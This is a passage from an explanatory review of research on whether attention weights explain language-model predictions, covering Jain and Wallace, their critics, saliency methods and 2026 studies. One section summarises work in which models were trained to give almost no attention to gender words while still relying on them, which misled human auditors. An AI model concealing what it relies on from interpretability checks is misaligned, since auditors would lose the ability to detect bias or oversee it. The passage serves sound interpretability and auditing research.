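Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and computes a vector for each word. One attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text has a single row of weights, which people often display as a heat map over the words. Jain and Wallace's argument rests on two premises about what should follow if these weights explain the prediction:

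1. The weights should agree with other measures of how important each word is.
2. Different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they do not, they are an equally good explanation of the same prediction.

To test the first premise, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by importance, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. For $n$ words without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

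where $C$ is the number of pairs of words that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If attention ranks four words 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other measure ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs agree and tau is 4/6, or 0.67.

One importance measure was the gradient, which is how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly and the attention weights are held fixed. On the IMDB film reviews, tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so both measures ranked about two thirds of word pairs in the same order. On posts about baseball and hockey from 20 Newsgroups, tau averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Attention's correlations with leave-one-out removal were similar or lower. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent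 network with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

The higher figure follows partly from how the gradient is calculated. In the simple model, a word affects the output only through its own vector, which is multiplied by the word's attention weight, so the gradient, taken with the weights held fixed, contains that weight as a factor. But leave-one-out removal, which lets the weights change, also agreed much better with attention in the simple model.

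Tau can also be low when attention and gradients agree about the words that matter. Suppose that 10 words of a 179-word review, the average length in IMDB, determine the prediction. If attention and gradients rank these ten identically at the top but order the other 169 at random, tau averages 0.11. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem, but point out that such noise should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out removal. On average, those two measures correlated considerably better with each other than either did with attention. This comparison only partly answers the objection, since attention could be noisier than the other two measures among unimportant words.

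To test the second premise, they kept the word vectors and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance defined earlier), which has a maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For many texts, the divergence came close to that maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

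The main exception was a set of hospital discharge summaries in which the model had to detect diabetes. When the model classified a patient as diabetic, changing the attention weights usually did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction fails if the model stops attending to them.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the test of alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce them all. The trained layers had also learned to work with the weights the attention layer computes. A classifier that reduces 179 vectors to one number can reach that number in many ways, much as a transformer head can give the same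 output with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention may provide an explanation, even if it isn't the only one.

They first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training the same classifiers with every attention weight fixed at $1/n$. They then compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The table shows their results beside Jain and Wallace's correlations and gives a range where the two classes differ.

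| Dataset | Tau with gradients, recurrent encoder | F1, trained weights | F1, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.964 | 0.960 |

The trained attention weights made almost no difference on AG News and 20 Newsgroups, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets from their later tests. The lowest correlations in the table therefore come from a task that hardly needed attention. This explains why shuffling the weights would leave the predictions unchanged there, but it also means that an attention map from such a model would explain its predictions poorly.

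Next, they trained each classifier from eight random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. On SST, the maps were very similar across runs. On the diabetes task, maps for negative cases varied a lot, so finding very different alternative weights for those cases is less surprising than it first seems.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also built a stricter test, in which they trained a single model to match the original's predictions on every text while making its attention as different as possible. On IMDB, one such model had an average divergence of 0.62 from the original attention weights, close to the maximum, and an F1 score of 0.905. On the diabetes task, F1 stayed at 0.775 up to a divergence of 0.41 but fell to 0.690 at 0.65. They concluded that attention weights are easy to manipulate in most of these tasks, though less easy than they had appeared from the earlier search on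 individual texts.

Finally, they tested whether the maps contain useful information about the words. They trained a simpler network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
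| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights gave the best results on three of the four datasets. On Anemia, the adversarial weights did equally well, but even uniform weights scored 0.873 there, and the adversary's attention was closer to the original model's than on the other datasets.

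The original attention weights are therefore not arbitrary, since they pick out words that are informative on their own. But this test measures how useful the weights are to another network, not whether they are faithful to how the recurrent model made its prediction. The recurrent model could have computed its answer from many words and then put its attention weight on a few that match that answer.

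The trained adversary's success has a similar limitation, because this kind of test assumes, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, that two models with the same predictions use the same reasoning process. If they don't, each map could be faithful to its own model. The adversary on IMDB shows that a model's predictions don't determine its attention map, but not that the original map misrepresents the original model.

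### Removing weights from trained classifiers

Testing a single unchanged model avoids that assumption. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero in classifiers with five or ten classes, rescaled the rest and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of texts neither removal changed the decision. This alone is weak evidence against attention as an explanation, because several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic.

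Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed. If attention ranks the vectors by importance, removing the largest weights first should change the decision quickly. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

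This gradient measures how much the decision would change if a vector received slightly more weight. It depends on the vector's content and not directly on its current weight. Ranking vectors by the gradient alone, which ignores the size of the weights, often worked better than ranking them by weight. Ranking them by the product of gradient and weight usually worked slightly better still, which is consistent with the case for measuring contributions instead of weights.

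The encoder made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the vectors before the decision changed. Decisions changed much sooner with an encoder that mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention weights also ranked importance about as well as gradients or better. A recurrent encoder apparently spreads the information from a few words over many vectors, so a weight on one vector no longer corresponds to the word at that position.

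### Attention trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately trained models to give almost no attention to chosen words while still relying on them. In one task, BERT had to identify a person's gender from a biography, which the researchers had labelled using its pronouns. With the pronouns anonymised, its accuracy was 72.8 per cent. With the pronouns left in, an ordinary model was 100 per cent accurate and gave them 80.8 per cent of its attention. The model trained to avoid attending to the pronouns gave them less than 0.001 per cent and was still 99.9 per cent accurate.

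Pruthi and colleagues traced how this happened in simpler models. In a recurrent model, setting the remaining attention on pronouns to zero left more than 99 per cent of predictions correct, because the encoder had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A model without an encoder could not do this, but its vectors for the pronouns became much longer, which compensated for the small attention weights. Measuring contribution lengths would help to reveal this compensation, but not the transfer of information to neighbouring words.

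They then showed three graduate students predictions from models that classified people as physicians or surgeons, partly on the basis of gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when they saw the ordinary attention maps, but none when they saw the manipulated ones, although the models still used gender to reach about 96 per cent accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy (2.67) as the originals (3.00). Three participants is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

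The manipulated maps were plausible because they still highlighted relevant words such as "medicine". These experiments show that a low attention weight doesn't prove that a model ignores a word, though they don't show that ordinary training produces deceptive maps. An auditor who relied on attention would also need to know how the developer had trained the model.

### Saliency methods as an alternative

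Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that much of this dispute is about the wrong tool. Saliency methods directly address a developer's question about which input words mattered for a prediction, because they typically follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes only one step of it.

Sensitivity is how strongly the output would respond to a change in an input, while saliency is how much the input's actual value contributed to the output. For the function $f = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ with $x_1 = 0.01$ and $x_2 = 10$, the output is 30 times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but $x_2$ contributes 1 to the output and $x_1$ only 0.03. A gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input gives a measure of saliency.

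This product can fail when the output has levelled off. If $f(x)$ equals $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, the gradient at $x = 3$ is 0, although $x$ produced the whole output. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline $b$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big).$$

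Here $m$ is the number of steps. With a baseline of 0 and many steps, the average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods also have weaknesses. Some are unreliable, removing words can create inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and one score per word cannot express how words act in combination. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that attributions often measure local sensitivity, which may differ from the effect of a meaningful intervention. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a diffusion language model on texts with masked tokens, so a mask can replace a removed token and the input still resembles the training data. This reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but only for models trained that way.

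### From one attention layer to a deep transformer

The finding that predictions hardly depend on the attention weights may not hold for transformers, which can move information between words only through attention. A recurrent encoder does this without attention, which can make the attention layer above it nearly redundant.

Even in recurrent models, attention matters more for some tasks than for others. When Pruthi and colleagues replaced trained attention weights with uniform ones in English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 18.5. But they also trained a model to reduce its attention to the aligned source words from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent of the weight, and it still scored 23.7. A task can therefore need attention but not the particular pattern that people expect.

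Transformers also mix information before attention, in every layer after the first. Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders suggests that weights should be most informative where the vectors are least mixed. This agrees with the advantage of first-layer weights in Abnar and Zuidema's verb task. In transformers too, a token's attention weight can differ from how much content it contributes. Attention sinks, for example, receive large weights but have short value vectors.

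When Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated deceptive attention in BERT, they blocked attention between the chosen words and the rest of the text in every layer, and manipulated only the attention from the marker token that BERT uses for classification. An ordinary transformer has many more indirect routes for the same information, so it would probably be easier to keep the use of that information from showing in one set of attention weights.

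In a deep transformer, researchers must also choose which map to examine, a choice they did not face with classifiers that had one row of weights per text. A researcher who searches thousands of maps for one that highlights sensible words is selecting for plausibility. Serrano and Smith point out that language models have so many possible outputs that almost any removal might change the top choice, so their test needs a different measure of change for these models.

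### Interventions since 2025

Recent methods often use attention as only one part of an explanation. Examples include GMAR and the head loadings of Kamath and colleagues, who also changed a model's prediction by intervening on the attention scores of a small share of its heads.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried a much broader intervention on four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help models retain information over the length of a clause. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer, which raised the average attention to them by 16 to 24 per cent at a distance of five tokens.

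The extra attention did not change the behaviour of GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and its positive and negative effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled. LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, but the evidence is preliminary because Dangal and Shakya ran only two random seeds on each LLaMA model. In a separate experiment, inserting commas between neighbouring content words improved predictions 40 to 80 tokens away. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through what the model computes at their positions rather than through the amount of attention they receive.

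Dangal and Shakya measured behaviour at distances of 40 to 90 tokens but did not check how much attention had changed at those distances. Raising attention in all heads at once could also help some heads and disrupt others. The results suggest that more average attention to function words does not improve these models, but they don't show that attention in individual heads is unimportant. Kamath and colleagues' selective intervention shows that attention in particular heads can matter a great deal.

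Bastings and Filippova report that Grimsley and colleagues object to any causal reading of attention, on the grounds that nobody can change attention in a neural network while keeping all other variables the same. Researchers can answer part of this objection by freezing the attention of the other heads, as Kamath and colleagues did. The vectors in later layers still change, but those changes are how the intervention affects the output.

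### Agreement across 67 models

If many different maps could support the same predictions, separately trained models might be expected to attend to different words. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 language models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters on 850 documents. For each token, they added up the lengths of its contributions over all heads and queries, and divided by the total for the document:

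$$A_j = \frac{\sum_h \sum_i \lVert c^{h}_{ij} \rVert}{\sum_m \sum_h \sum_i \lVert c^{h}_{im} \rVert}.$$

Because the models split text into tokens differently, Maiorca and colleagues assigned each token's score to its characters. They also removed the average effect of position in the document, so that a shared preference for early tokens could not produce the agreement. The rank correlation between each model's scores and the consensus of the other models then averaged 0.87. It was 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document, so the agreement depends on the text.

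The averaged maps are therefore not arbitrary choices from the many that would give similar outputs. But agreement between models does not show that a map is faithful, since all 67 models could put weight on the same words without relying on them. Maiorca and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly in Qwen2.5-0.5B by estimating how sensitive all later outputs are to each input token. This sensitivity had an average rank correlation of 0.635 with the scores, which combine attention weights with the lengths of the transformed value vectors. With attention weights alone, the correlation was 0.534.

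These are Spearman correlations, which are usually larger than Kendall's tau. If the data were normally distributed, 0.635 and 0.534 would correspond to taus of about 0.45 and 0.37. These values are similar to most of Jain and Wallace's results for recurrent classifiers, although the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different kinds of influence.

The correlation may also have little to do with the attention mechanism. Maiorca and colleagues found that token influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention layers, agrees with transformers' attention scores about as well as token influence in a transformer does. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, models with similar predictions must have similar patterns of influence. The shared patterns may therefore mostly reflect which words in a text help to predict later ones. The scores also cannot explain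 one particular prediction, because they are averaged over every head and query.

### Claims that need an intervention

Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary with the model, the task and the input. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention was a better guide to the prediction for texts about patients classified as diabetic than for most other texts. In language models, attention is a better guide in retrieval heads than in most other heads. Researchers learned this in both cases by changing or disabling attention and observing the output.

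The evidence required depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This head gave most of its weight to the word "waste" | The attention map |
| This head usually attends to the previous token | Maps from many varied texts |
| This head read nothing directly from a masked position | A weight of exactly 0 in the map |
| The word "waste" made the prediction negative | Replacing the word and comparing predictions |
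| This head carried the information that changed the answer | Disabling the head, or inserting its output from another run |
| The model would have answered differently had it attended elsewhere | Changing the attention scores and running the rest of the model |
| The model does not use gender | Changing all indications of gender and checking that predictions stay the same |

A small weight is much weaker evidence against a direct transfer of information than a weight of exactly 0, which normally comes from a mask or from rounding. Even an exact 0 rules out a direct transfer only in that head and layer.

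Replacing "she" with "he" may not be enough to test the claim that the model ignores gender, since a biography can also indicate gender through a first name or the name of a school. If changing only these details changes the prediction, the model uses them, whatever its attention map looks like. If the prediction stays the same, the test supports the claim only for the details the auditor changed and the kinds of text tested.
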